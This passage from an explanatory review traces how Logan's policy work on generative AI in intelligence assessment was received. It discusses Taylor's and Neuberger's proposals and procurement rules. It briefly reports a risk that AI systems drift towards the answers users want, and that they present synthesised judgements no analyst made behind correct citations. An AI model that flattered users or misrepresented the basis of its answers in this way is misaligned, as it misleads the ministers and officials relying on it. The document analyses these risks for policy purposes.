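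Taylor also warns of dangers, including false confidence and systems that drift towards the answers their users want. Tailoring could also undermine shared understanding, for example if two ministers came to the same meeting with different answers to the same question. He concludes that agencies should redesign their products to make human judgement more visible. The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next*, an earlier article about the project behind his argument, raises the question of whether intelligence drawn out by generative AI is intelligence at all. The project had support from the consultancy KPMG and from Fivecast, which sells software for open-source intelligence. Both have a commercial interest in agencies adopting such tools, though Taylor is frank about the risks.

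Logan does not discuss officials who query a model themselves in her brief, but her procurement rules would cover such a system because it would be part of a decision-making chain. Her concerns apply most strongly to Taylor's first scenario, where the minister gets a judgement directly from the model, without an analyst.

Neuberger's version is safer because analysts have already weighed the evidence in each document, but the system's answer could still be a judgement that no analyst has made. For example, an assessment from March might call an attack unlikely, and one from June might report troops moving to the border. If a minister asks how likely an attack is, any answer that combines the two is a new judgement, even if every sentence has a correct citation. The system could show the date of each assessment and send the question to an analyst whenever the documents don't answer it. This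 would take longer, but the minister would learn that nobody had yet made the assessment.

### Reception of her work

None of these authors is known to have responded to Logan, and her only known response to any of them is her comments on Jessup's inquiry. The clearest citation of her article comes from Erskine and Miller, who cite it on AI's indirect role in decisions about war. They edited the journal issue that carried it, so their citation is weak evidence of its influence elsewhere. A 2022 article on rules for sharing security information, which she wrote with J. Chan and L. Bennett Moses, has had a wider scholarly audience, with 26 citations recorded by ANU.

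Her recommendations reached government. Erskine prepared the August 2025 report for the Department of Defence. An abridged version, also titled *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, went to the UN Secretary-General under a General Assembly resolution on military AI. It names Logan among the researchers. There is no known government response to her brief, published reply to her article or use of either in the Australian Parliament.

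Logan is not in Smith and Maude's published lists of interviews and submissions, though Hammond-Errey and Taylor are. This may be because public submissions closed in November 2023, before her article came out, and the reviewers were due to report in mid-2024, around the time of the roundtable. Agencies would rarely disclose what shaped their choice of AI tools, so the lack of a public response does not mean they rejected her advice.
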